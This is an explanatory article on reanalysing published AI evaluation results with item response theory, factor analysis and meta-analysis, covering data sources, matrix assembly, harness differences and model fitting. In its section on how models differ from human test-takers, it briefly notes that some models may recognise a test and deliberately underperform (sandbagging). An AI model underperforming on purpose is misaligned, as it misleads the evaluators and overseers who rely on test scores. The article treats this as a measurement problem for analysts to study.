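# Reanalysing AI evaluation results with item response theory, factor analysis and meta-analysis

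## What can be recovered from published evaluation results

Reanalysis of AI evaluation results is the statistical study of test scores that other people have already published. Developers, academics and independent testers have scored thousands of AI models on hundreds of benchmarks, and anyone can download much of this data. Analysts aim to learn what the published scores do not show directly, such as how hard each question was or whether two tests with different names measure the same ability. Most of the methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measuring abilities. Others come from medical statistics, where researchers routinely pool the results of many trials.

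A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each task is called an item, and might be a multiple-choice question, a bug to fix, or a harmful request that the model should refuse. The harness is the software and settings used to run the benchmark on a model. The headline result is nearly always an average score, the share of items that the model got right. These averages are calculated from a response matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. A score matrix is much smaller and holds only the averages, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

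*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 161 models to 11,873 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. This gave 1.9 million marked answers, compared with 161 numbers if each model had been reported only as an average.

### What an average leaves out

Here is an invented response matrix for four models and six items. Items 1 to 3 form an arithmetic benchmark, and items 4 to 6 form a benchmark of legal questions.

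| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Models that passed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |

B and C both score 50%. The only item both passed is item 1, which every model passed, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Of the other items, B passed those on arithmetic and failed those on law. C failed item 2, which even D passed, but passed item 6, which even A failed.

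There are several ways to read C's row. C may be more able than B, because fewer models passed the items it got right. It may be good at law and bad at arithmetic. Its developer may have accidentally trained it on the legal questions. Or the answer key for item 6 may be wrong, in which case A lost a mark it had earned. The 50% score fits all of these explanations, and so does the whole matrix, because it covers only four models. With four hundred models, an analyst could begin to tell the explanations apart, for instance by checking whether other models that are strong in law also pass item 6. The simplest item response model uses only the totals, so it gives B and C the same ability. Item response models that do separate them give little weight to an item that strong models tend to fail, so a rare success does not automatically count for more.

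The ability that an average score reflects also depends on how hard the items were. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) shows this with pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers built ability scales from the answers of about 1,000 online workers per set of items, then placed a neural network on them. On an easy set of implications, the network got 96.5% right, and its estimated ability was at the 45th percentile of the workers. On a harder set of contradictions, it got only 78.9% right but was at the 96th percentile. The 45th percentile is an imprecise estimate, because an average worker gets nearly all of the easy pairs right, so those pairs can hardly distinguish an average respondent from a good one. This limitation of the items can't be seen from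 the 96.5% score alone.

An item's average score has a similar weakness. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), consider an item that only 10% of systems get right. If those are the best systems, the item is hard and distinguishes strong systems from the rest, but if they are a mix of good and bad systems, it may be mostly noise.

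Gaps in item difficulty matter too. Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a benchmark with a third of its items at difficulty 0 to 1, a third at 2 to 3 and a third at 6 to 7. The leading model has an ability of 4 on the same scale. A challenger will not reliably overtake it until its own ability passes 6, because the benchmark has no items between 3 and 6 that could show the improvement.

### Correlation, latent variables, reliability and validity

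Analysts usually start judging whether two benchmarks measure the same thing by looking at their correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. In the invented matrix, the four models score 3, 3, 1 and 2 in arithmetic and 2, 0, 2 and 0 in law, which gives a correlation of −0.30. Leaving out model C changes it to 0.50. Four models are too few to draw conclusions from, but an unusual group of models can shift the correlation in a much larger table in the same way.

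Correlations between benchmarks can be strong enough to change how one reads a score. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. Two of these, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. Abilities on both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering requests that merely look harmful. If a single safety score averages all three, a more cautious model gains on the first two and loses on the third.

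The study of such tables goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He had inferred a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains a pattern in what is observed. The correlations showed that the activities had something in common, and how much, but Spearman considered finding out what it consisted of "a later and very different task".

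Scores also contain random error, which weakens the correlations between them. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement would come out the same if repeated. To show its effect, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target, and treated each shot as an inaccurate measurement of the number aimed at. Their hits correlated at only 0.52. The man's own rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, and correcting for this unreliability raised the correlation between the two shooters to 1.00, the right value because both had aimed at the same bands. For the same reason, two short, noisy benchmarks of a single ability can look like tests of two abilities. The correction needs care, because in one of Spearman's own comparisons it gave 1.04, an impossible value for a correlation.

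A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In the 2016 study by Lalor and colleagues, one item paired a sentence about soccer players with a sentence about football players, and the official answer was "contradiction". Many Americans would agree, but a reader from elsewhere might take the two words as synonyms. The item therefore partly measures where the respondent learned English, and repeating the test would not change that. Lalor and colleagues removed it. They also found that the remaining items measured separate abilities for recognising implication, contradiction and neither, although the benchmark has a single name.

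### Three families of method

Item response theory (IRT) estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty together, because a high score can come from a strong model or from easy items. In the basic version, the chance of a correct answer rises with the model's latent ability minus the item's difficulty. Fuller versions add the item's discrimination, which is how sharply that chance rises. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that the resulting ability estimates stay on a common scale even when different models answered different items, unlike raw pass rates. IRT assumes local independence, which means that answers to different items are unrelated once the analyst has accounted for ability. Six questions about one passage can easily violate this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage may fail all six.

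Factor analysis is a way to estimate how many abilities lie behind a set of scores. It finds a small number of latent variables, or factors, that approximately reproduce the correlations between the scores. The eight safety benchmarks needed three factors. In capability benchmarks, where scores correlate strongly, a single general factor often accounts for much of the correlation.

Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Suppose twenty papers each report how much a prompting technique raises scores. The meta-analyst takes each paper's effect and its uncertainty, gives more weight to the more precise results, and estimates an average effect. The heterogeneity, which is the real variation in effect between studies beyond what sampling error would produce, is just as important. If the technique helps on mathematics and hurts on translation, the average may not describe its effect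 on either. Weighting also cannot recover results that were never published.

### From school examinations to machine learning

Factor analysis grew out of Spearman's work, and IRT came out of educational testing about half a century later. In *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, a report for the American Educational Testing Service, Lord (1951) started from the problem that the particular items in a test can sharply change the distribution of scores, so the scores reflect the test as well as the people who took it. Georg Rasch in Denmark and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld worked on related ideas independently. IRT became widely used only when computers became cheap enough in the late 1970s and 1980s. Many large testing programmes now use it to build and score their tests, as Livingston (2020) explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*. These programmes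 include the SAT and the Graduate Record Examination.

The 2016 study by Lalor and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first to use IRT in natural language processing. They built their test from people's responses and then gave it to a single neural network. In the same year, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) as test-takers instead of people, with individual data points as the items. They tested 128 classifiers from 15 families, plus a few artificial ones, including one that was always right and one that was always wrong. In a toy data set of 200 points, the researchers deliberately added noise to 20, and these were exactly the points that weak classifiers passed more often than strong ones. The noisy points distorted the ability estimates so badly that many classifiers ranked above the perfect one until the researchers removed the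 points. The same four researchers published a journal article on the subject, *Item response theory in AI*, in 2019.

Human respondents are expensive and rarely answer more than about a hundred questions, so Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) used neural networks instead in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*. For each of two language tasks, they trained 1,000 networks of one design, varying how much training data each received and how many of the labels were wrong. Items that were hard for the networks tended to be hard for people, but the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.50, depending on the task and the type of network, so an item's difficulty depends a good deal on who is taking the test. Noise in the human data cannot explain the gap, because difficulties estimated from two halves of the human respondents correlated at about 0.99.

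Rodriguez and colleagues then applied IRT to systems submitted to a real leaderboard. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of items, ranked the systems on each, and compared the rankings. Rankings by estimated ability agreed more closely between samples than rankings by average accuracy, especially when the samples were small, though the researchers describe the improvement as modest. Software was an obstacle in these years because it was designed for the smaller datasets that come from testing people. In timing tests by Lalor and Rodriguez (2022), a popular package did not reliably finish with more than 1,000 items, while their replacement handled more than 100,000.

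All this was early, small-scale work. Studies now cover thousands of models. An "item" can also be a whole data set instead of a single question, and *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* applies the method to 509 of them.

### How models differ from human test-takers

One difficulty in applying methods that psychologists developed on people to models is that there are few models. Human data sets tend to have thousands of test-takers, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models and 5,067 usable items. With so few test-takers, an item can look excellent by luck. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the researchers split the models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. Those items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Statistical constraints on extreme estimates raised this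 to 68%, but chance still explained a good part of the items' apparent quality.

Counting models overstates the evidence because many models are related. Developers release the same design in several sizes, outsiders retrain one base model in many versions, and rival companies train on much of the same text. IRT assumes that different test-takers respond independently, but a mistake shared by a hundred versions of one base model is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

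The choice of models also sets the scale. An ability of 1.2 usually means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of those who took the test. That is informative when they are a national sample of pupils, but for AI the population is whichever systems people have built and scored. The conference tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* describes this notion of a population as often too "volatile/arbitrary", with the result that one system's ability depends on the abilities of the others. Adding a hundred weak models to the response matrix would raise the ability estimate of every existing model on this kind of scale, even though none of those models had changed.

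Finally, developers know the main benchmarks when they build models. They can choose training data to suit them, and may train on the test items themselves without noticing. Some models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Spearman encountered a mild version of this problem in people. Marks from Columbia University showed much less of the regular pattern that he had found among schoolchildren. He attributed this to specialisation, because students chose the subjects that served their purposes and divided their effort accordingly. He argued that finding natural correlations required studying pupils who took every subject on roughly equal terms. No comparable setting exists for AI models, so two benchmarks may correlate because they draw on one ability or because the same developers worked hard on both.

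## Assembling the record and choosing a method

Results are published as item-level data, which fill a response matrix, or as benchmark-level averages, which fill a score matrix. An analyst can average item-level data into scores but cannot recover item responses from averages, so the first step is to decide which level the research question needs.

| Question | Data needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
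| How able is each model, and how hard is each item? | Response matrix | Item response theory |
| Which items are faulty or uninformative? | Response matrix | Item response theory, or simpler item statistics |
| How do models compare if they took different benchmarks? | Score matrix in which the models' benchmarks overlap | An item response model with whole benchmarks as its items |
| How many abilities lie behind the scores? | Score matrix with many models for each pair of benchmarks | Factor analysis |
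| Does a technique raise scores in general? | Effects and their uncertainties from many papers | Meta-analysis |

The number of models matters too. A response matrix with twelve models and a thousand items holds 12,000 answers, but each item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from only twelve of them. With so few, the share of models that passed an item is a safer statistic than the estimates from a full item response model.

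### Public sources

The main source of item-level data on open models is Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which is now archived. It has covered over 11,000 models since 2023, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. The results table for the first version has about 7,260 rows, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. The table for the second version, which began in June 2024 and used six benchmarks, has about 4,580. Each model has its own file of item-level results, usually with about 43,200 rows. Some files have as few as 9,400 rows or as many as 80,900, probably because some runs were incomplete and others were repeats. Matching models item by item is therefore safer than assuming that rows correspond across files.

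HELM, a Stanford project, also runs the tests itself and publishes item-level records. Central testing produces dense data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) used HELM's public results to build a score matrix of 83 models and 207 benchmarks, and 57% of its cells had a score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes benchmark-level data on leading models and combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability. Epoch's table distinguishes model versions and reasoning budgets. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning has its own row, which also gives the plain model name.

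*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and accepts results from almost anywhere. It introduces a common format for evaluation results and a public database in that format, with programs that convert the logs of three popular harnesses. The database has about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. These would fill less than 0.5% of a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and most of the rest come from leaderboards. When two results conflict, the database keeps both without marking which is correct. This makes it a good archive, but the analyst still has to turn it into a matrix.

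The OpenEval repository holds only item-level results. It has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, or roughly 67 per item. Some of its data sets cover 252 models and others only 11. The accompanying position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should publish the item-level results with it. Every benchmark run already produces these results, but evaluators usually discard them after calculating the average.

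The paper's best example is a task from bAbI, an older benchmark, that is supposed to test basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to pass them and found three clusters, which closely matched the items' answers. All 240 items whose answer was "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf" fell into another. Models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name, so the score partly measures that habit instead of deduction, which can't be detected from the average score alone.

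One objection to publishing items and answers is that they can more easily end up in training data. The OpenEval researchers reply that developers can only filter out test items they know about, and that outsiders need item-level results to investigate suspected contamination. But filtering helps only when developers want to do it. The researchers' other suggestions, such as delaying release or restricting access to verified users, address the problem more directly. Another objection is the extra work. Nobody has to rerun the models, since the responses already exist, but somebody has to convert and check the files and maintain the shared archive.

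### Turning scattered scores into a matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research also assembled their own score matrix, to predict missing scores from known ones, and documented the process unusually well. They began with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from each model's release post, system card, technical report and Hugging Face page. These documents usually compare the model with competitors, so the researchers added the competitors to the list and repeated the process until no new models appeared. They then filled gaps from six leaderboards. The matrix covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) contained a score.

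**Merging duplicates.** The same model often appears under several names. In the Every Eval Ever database, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has another 604. Unless the two spellings are merged, the model's scores are split across two rows. The database also lists "Human" as a model, with 545 runs, which puts it among the 25 most-tested. Merging too freely is also a mistake, particularly with benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-5 score of 0.994 that was listed under "MATH" but came from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, whereas the full MATH benchmark has 12,500. To prevent such mix-ups, it records five levels for each score: the family of benchmarks, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the subset and the metric.

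The metric can matter as much as the items. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues found that the same predictions from Llama-2-7B gave a perplexity of 5.47 on one text collection when the calculation divided by the number of tokens, and 8.79 when it divided by the number of words. Putting both kinds of figure in one column creates false differences between models, and forgetting that lower is better reverses the sign of every correlation with that column.

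Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one row per model and one column per benchmark family. If a model had no score on the chosen version of a benchmark, they allowed a score from another version only if it used the same scale. This left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores. Deciding which benchmarks belong to one family takes judgement. The final matrix has separate columns for Terminal-Bench 1.0, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Terminal-Bench Hard, and for two editing modes of the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot. It also includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is an average of several benchmarks. A composite correlates with its components by construction, so it is best to leave it out when estimating how many abilities the scores reflect.

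**Resolving conflicts.** When sources gave different scores for the same model and benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave priority to the release post, then the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face model card and finally the leaderboards. They broke ties in favour of the more recent source. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they used the 100% in OpenAI's release post and kept the 99% from a model card as an alternative. A fixed order prevents analysts from picking whichever number suits them, but this one ranks the developer's own figure above an independent one. Putting leaderboards first would make more sense for ranking models, since a leaderboard usually tests all its models in the same way. The released data include the rejected scores, so anyone can try both orders and see whether the conclusions change.

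**Choosing a setting.** Many recent models have adjustable reasoning effort, which affects their results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose one canonical setting per model, usually the one its developer emphasised. For GPT-5.2 this was the highest reasoning effort, with no tools and a single attempt at each problem. The alternative is to give each setting its own row. That suits a study of how extra reasoning affects results, but in most other analyses the extra rows are near-copies, and one can be predicted from another with hardly any information about ability.

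**Filtering.** The last step was to remove models and benchmarks with too few scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark. Removing a benchmark can leave a model with fewer than 15 scores, so the filter has to run repeatedly until nothing changes. The table shows what different thresholds would have kept.

| Minimum scores per model and per benchmark | Cells filled | Scores kept | Models × benchmarks |
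|---|---|---|---|
| None, before merging | 7.6% | 4,493 | 188 × 316 |
| None, after merging | 7.6% | 4,177 | 181 × 304 |
| 15 and 8 (chosen) | 23.3% | 2,604 | 84 × 133 |
| 15 and 12 | 36.7% | 1,811 | 61 × 81 |
| 15 and 16 | 47.6% | 1,337 | 53 × 53 |
| 20 and 8 | 35.0% | 1,885 | 49 × 110 |
| 20 and 16 | n/a | 0 | Nothing left |

With minimums of 20 and 16, each round of removals pushes more rows and columns below the threshold until nothing remains. The researchers call their thresholds of 15 and 8 a compromise, and these still discard more than half of the models and 42% of the original scores. The remaining models are mostly recent and from large companies, so conclusions from the filtered matrix apply to that group. Strict filters can also make a method look better than it is, because they remove the models and benchmarks about which least is known.

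The problem is growing. By the August 2026 version of the data, the number of benchmarks had risen from 316 to 712, but the number of models had risen only to 283. Just over 4% of cells had a score before filtering, and 15.0% did after the same filter was applied.

### Harness differences and undisclosed settings

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depending on the harness, the software used to run the test. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that gaps of up to 20 points between nominally identical evaluations are not uncommon. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite more routine differences of over 5 points between harnesses, and of 1 to 3 points between repeated runs of one model with the same prompts.

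Adding items to a benchmark reduces sampling error but does not remove differences between harnesses. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 items. For a model that gets 60% of them right, the standard error from sampling items is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 12,032), or about 0.45 percentage points. A 5-point harness difference is about 11 times as large, and if a statistical model allows only for sampling error, that difference will appear as a difference in ability.

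The harm this does depends on which scores it affects. If a harness lowers every model's score on a benchmark by 5 points, the benchmark looks harder than it is, but the ranking of models and the correlations with other benchmarks stay the same. If each developer uses its own harness, some models gain an advantage over others. Factor analysis may then find a factor that separates one company's models from another's but reflects only how the companies ran the tests.

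Item-level data have a similar problem. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one reasoning task, the official answers from the Pythia models were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. On another task, the official run and the rerun had used entirely different items because the order of the source data had changed. The database's conversion program can also add errors, because for one harness it records an answer as wrong if it finds no numerical score. In an item response model, all these zeros would lower the ability estimates or raise the difficulty estimates. Analysts should therefore check for blank answers and missing scores before fitting a model, and match items by their text, since item numbers can change between runs.

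Test settings are rarely available, so an analyst usually cannot correct for them by including them in the statistical model. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 93.9%, and the maximum length of an answer was missing for 95.6%. None of the results on benchmarks that test models as agents included the plan the agent was to follow or the limits on its run.

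The researchers also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the outside reports filled in 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' reports filled in 0.0%. Some of the missing settings may have been reported but not collected, since a temperature given in a PDF appendix does not automatically reach a database. Either way, anyone reanalysing the results has to check the original documents for the missing settings.

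### Developer-reported scores

Developers have an interest in good results and can choose the prompt, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts to get them. Checking their figures requires a second source, which is usually unavailable. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Among the pairs with several reporters, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5% between parties. The proportion was 51.9% in the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric. These cases are few and probably unrepresentative, and the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. On a competition with 30 problems, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points. Even so, disagreement is common enough that a single reported score should have a wider margin of error than its sample size suggests.

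The share of a matrix's scores that comes from developers can be hard to establish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that roughly half of their scores came from outside the model's own provider, but in their breakdown of the final matrix, about four in five come from the provider's own materials. An analyst can use the sources recorded with each score to count the developer-reported scores directly and to repeat the analysis without them.

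### Scores nobody ran or published

Most cells in a public score matrix are empty, and not by chance. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and new models often have scores on different benchmarks from old ones. Whether the gaps matter depends on why they exist. If nobody ran weak models on a very hard benchmark, its average score will be misleadingly high. An item response model can correct for this, because it can estimate the weak models' ability from their other scores. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", which, confusingly, means that the gaps depend only on information the analyst has.

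The correction fails if a score is missing because it was bad. For example, a developer might test a model on ten equally hard benchmarks and publish only the best five scores. If the ten scores are normally distributed around the model's true level with a standard deviation of 5 points, the published scores will average about 3.7 points above that level. Readers can't detect this bias from the published data, and a method that uses the published scores to estimate the other five will overestimate them too.

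Gaps also leave few models with scores on both benchmarks in a pair. In the Microsoft matrix, GDPval, which tests professional tasks, and WideSearch, which tests web search, correlate at 0.99. Only five models had scores on both, all among the most advanced at the time, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the correlation to this small and unusual group. It is therefore weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure the same ability. Every correlation table should give the number of models shared by each pair.

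### Near-duplicate models

Open leaderboards contain many related models, so simply counting models overstates the amount of independent evidence. People can create related models by retraining a base model or by combining the parameters of several models, which is called merging. The Open LLM Leaderboard includes several merges based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose names differ only in the merge method and two numerical settings.

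A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the overstatement. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and members of a family correlate at *r* on the quantity of interest, the effective number of independent models is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 400 models in families of ten and a correlation of 0.8, this is 400 / 8.2, or about 49. Confidence intervals that assume 400 independent models would be nearly three times too narrow. Large families also bias the estimates towards their own results. If fifty versions of one base model all fail an item because of a gap in that model's training data, the item will look harder than it is for other models.

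Near-duplicates cause a further problem when researchers test a method by hiding some scores and predicting them. If a close relative of the hidden model remains in the data, the method can copy that relative's score. Hiding whole families gives a fairer test. Researchers can do this with the Open LLM Leaderboard because Hugging Face's results table lists each model's base model and whether it is a merge. Another column identifies models from official providers, so analysts can check whether the submitter makes a difference.

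Related models do not always change the results much. OpenEval used 122 models' answers to 1,000 MMLU-Pro items and recalculated item difficulty and discrimination with each developer's models left out in turn. The estimates remained fairly stable. This check is quick and shows whether a single developer's models are driving a result.

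## Fitting an item response model and checking the fit

Once the response matrix is clean, the analyst can choose a formula for the chance that a given model passes a given item. Four are common, and each after the first adds one more property of the item.

### From one parameter to four

The one-parameter form, or Rasch form after Georg Rasch, gives each item only a difficulty. For a model with ability θ and an item with difficulty b, the chance of success is

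P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model's chance of success depends only on the gap between θ and the difficulty b. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when θ is one unit above b, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The unit is called a logit, because θ − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

The two-parameter form, usually shortened to 2PL, adds the item's discrimination, a:

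P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, and an 88% chance if a is 2. If a is 0, every model has a 50% chance, so the item gives no information about a model's ability. The Rasch form is the special case in which all items have the same discrimination.

Under both forms, a very weak model almost always fails. That is wrong for a multiple-choice question with four options, where blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The three-parameter form therefore adds a floor, c:

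P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the floor, c, as the chance that a minimally capable model passes by luck or another route that needs no knowledge. With a floor of 0.25, a model whose ability equals b succeeds 62.5% of the time, so b no longer marks the 50% point. Only models far below an item's difficulty provide evidence about its floor, and there may be few of them. The floor can instead be fixed in advance, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does.

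The four-parameter form replaces the 1 in (1 − c) with an upper limit, d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An upper limit below 1 makes sense if a faulty marking program rejects some correct answers, because then even the best model cannot reach 100%.

Papers use different notation, which can cause serious mistakes. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies a by 1.702, an old convention in psychometrics, so a discrimination of 1 in that paper equals 1.702 in the formulas above. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) writes aθ + b instead of a(θ − b). Its b measures how easy an item is, so using those values in the standard formula would make the easiest items look like the hardest. The difficulty in the sense used here is −b/a.

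### Likelihood, scale and information

Fitting means finding the abilities and item parameters that make the observed response matrix most probable. The likelihood is the probability of the whole matrix, treated as a function of those unknown numbers. A cell contributes P if the model passed the item and 1 − P if it failed. Local independence allows the analyst to multiply the cells together:

L = product over all cells of P^x × (1 − P)^(1 − x)

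Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Software works with the logarithm of L because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store.

The likelihood does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose an origin and a unit, most often by setting the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Takayama and Shimizu also use constraints on the average item for some of their simulations. A third option is to keep the item parameters from an earlier fit. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* fits all models in a domain together, then holds the item parameters fixed while it re-estimates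 each model's ability from a subset of the items. This keeps the new estimates on the original scale, which would otherwise shift whenever the group of models changed.

The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, since reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves the success probabilities unchanged. Most software fixes the direction by requiring discriminations to be zero or positive. Qu and colleagues prove that this constraint determines the rank order of the abilities, provided that the abilities are not all equal and the discriminations are not all zero. The proof assumes that the success probabilities are known exactly, so it does not show how many models are needed to estimate them.

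Requiring discriminations to be positive can hide faulty items. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, the fit sets its discrimination to about zero, so the item looks merely uninformative when it may be faulty. Takayama and Shimizu, using models almost entirely from the archived Open LLM Leaderboard, found zero discrimination for 121 of 270 high school mathematics items in MMLU, but for only 5 of 193 items on government and politics. The mathematics items with positive discrimination had a median difficulty 2.3 standard deviations above the average ability, so many of the zeros may come from items that were too hard for these models.

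Once the item parameters are known, the analyst can calculate how much an item reveals about a model's ability. Without a floor or an upper limit, the item information is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The table shows how much information a weakly and a strongly discriminating item provide at different distances between the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 2 |
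|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

When a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, the more discriminating item gives as much information about ability as 16 of the less discriminating ones. When ability is three units away from the item's difficulty, it gives about a quarter as much information as one of them. High discrimination therefore helps only near the item's difficulty, which matters a great deal when choosing items for a shorter test.

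Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five items whose difficulty matches the ability being estimated give a standard error of 0.2 if a = 2 and 0.8 if a = 0.5. These standard errors are calculated as if the item parameters were known, so they are too small when the parameters are rough estimates.

### Two models with the same score

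Suppose a test has four items, all with difficulty 0. The first two have a discrimination of 0.5, and the last two have a discrimination of 2. Model E passes only the last two items and model F passes only the first two, so both score 2 out of 4.

In the 2PL, the most likely ability is the one at which the discrimination-weighted score equals its expected value:

sum of a × x = sum of a × P

Model E's weighted score is 2 + 2 = 4 out of a possible 5, and the expected weighted score reaches 4 when ability θ is about 0.86. Model F's weighted score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives an ability of about −0.86. The likelihood of E's four results also peaks at about 0.86, where it is 0.112, compared with 0.063 at 0 and 0.008 at −0.86. Under the Rasch form, where all items have equal weight, both models have an estimated ability of exactly 0.

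The next table keeps the models' answers the same and changes only the discriminations.

| Discriminations of the four items | Ability of E | Ability of F |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (Rasch) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 2, 2 | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| 2, 2, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.86 | 0.86 |

The ranking of E and F depends entirely on discriminations that the analyst estimated from other models' answers. If those estimates are mostly noise, the ranking is too. Even if the discriminations were known exactly, the standard error of each ability in the third row would be about 0.93, so four items are too few to show that E is better.

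It is debatable whether E should rank above F. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a 2025 position paper, points out that average accuracy and IRT ability are based on different theories of what a capability is, and that readers can easily mistake one for the other. If a buyer needs all four tasks done equally often, E and F are equally useful. The 2PL estimate instead measures how a model stands on whatever the highly discriminating items have in common.

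Takayama and Shimizu plotted the estimated ability of thousands of models on MMLU's government and politics questions against the average probability that each model gave to the correct option. The points formed several curved bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. Models with the same average therefore had different estimated abilities depending on their family. When the researchers weighted the average by each question's discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They note that this follows from the equation above and is not evidence that the family differences have disappeared.

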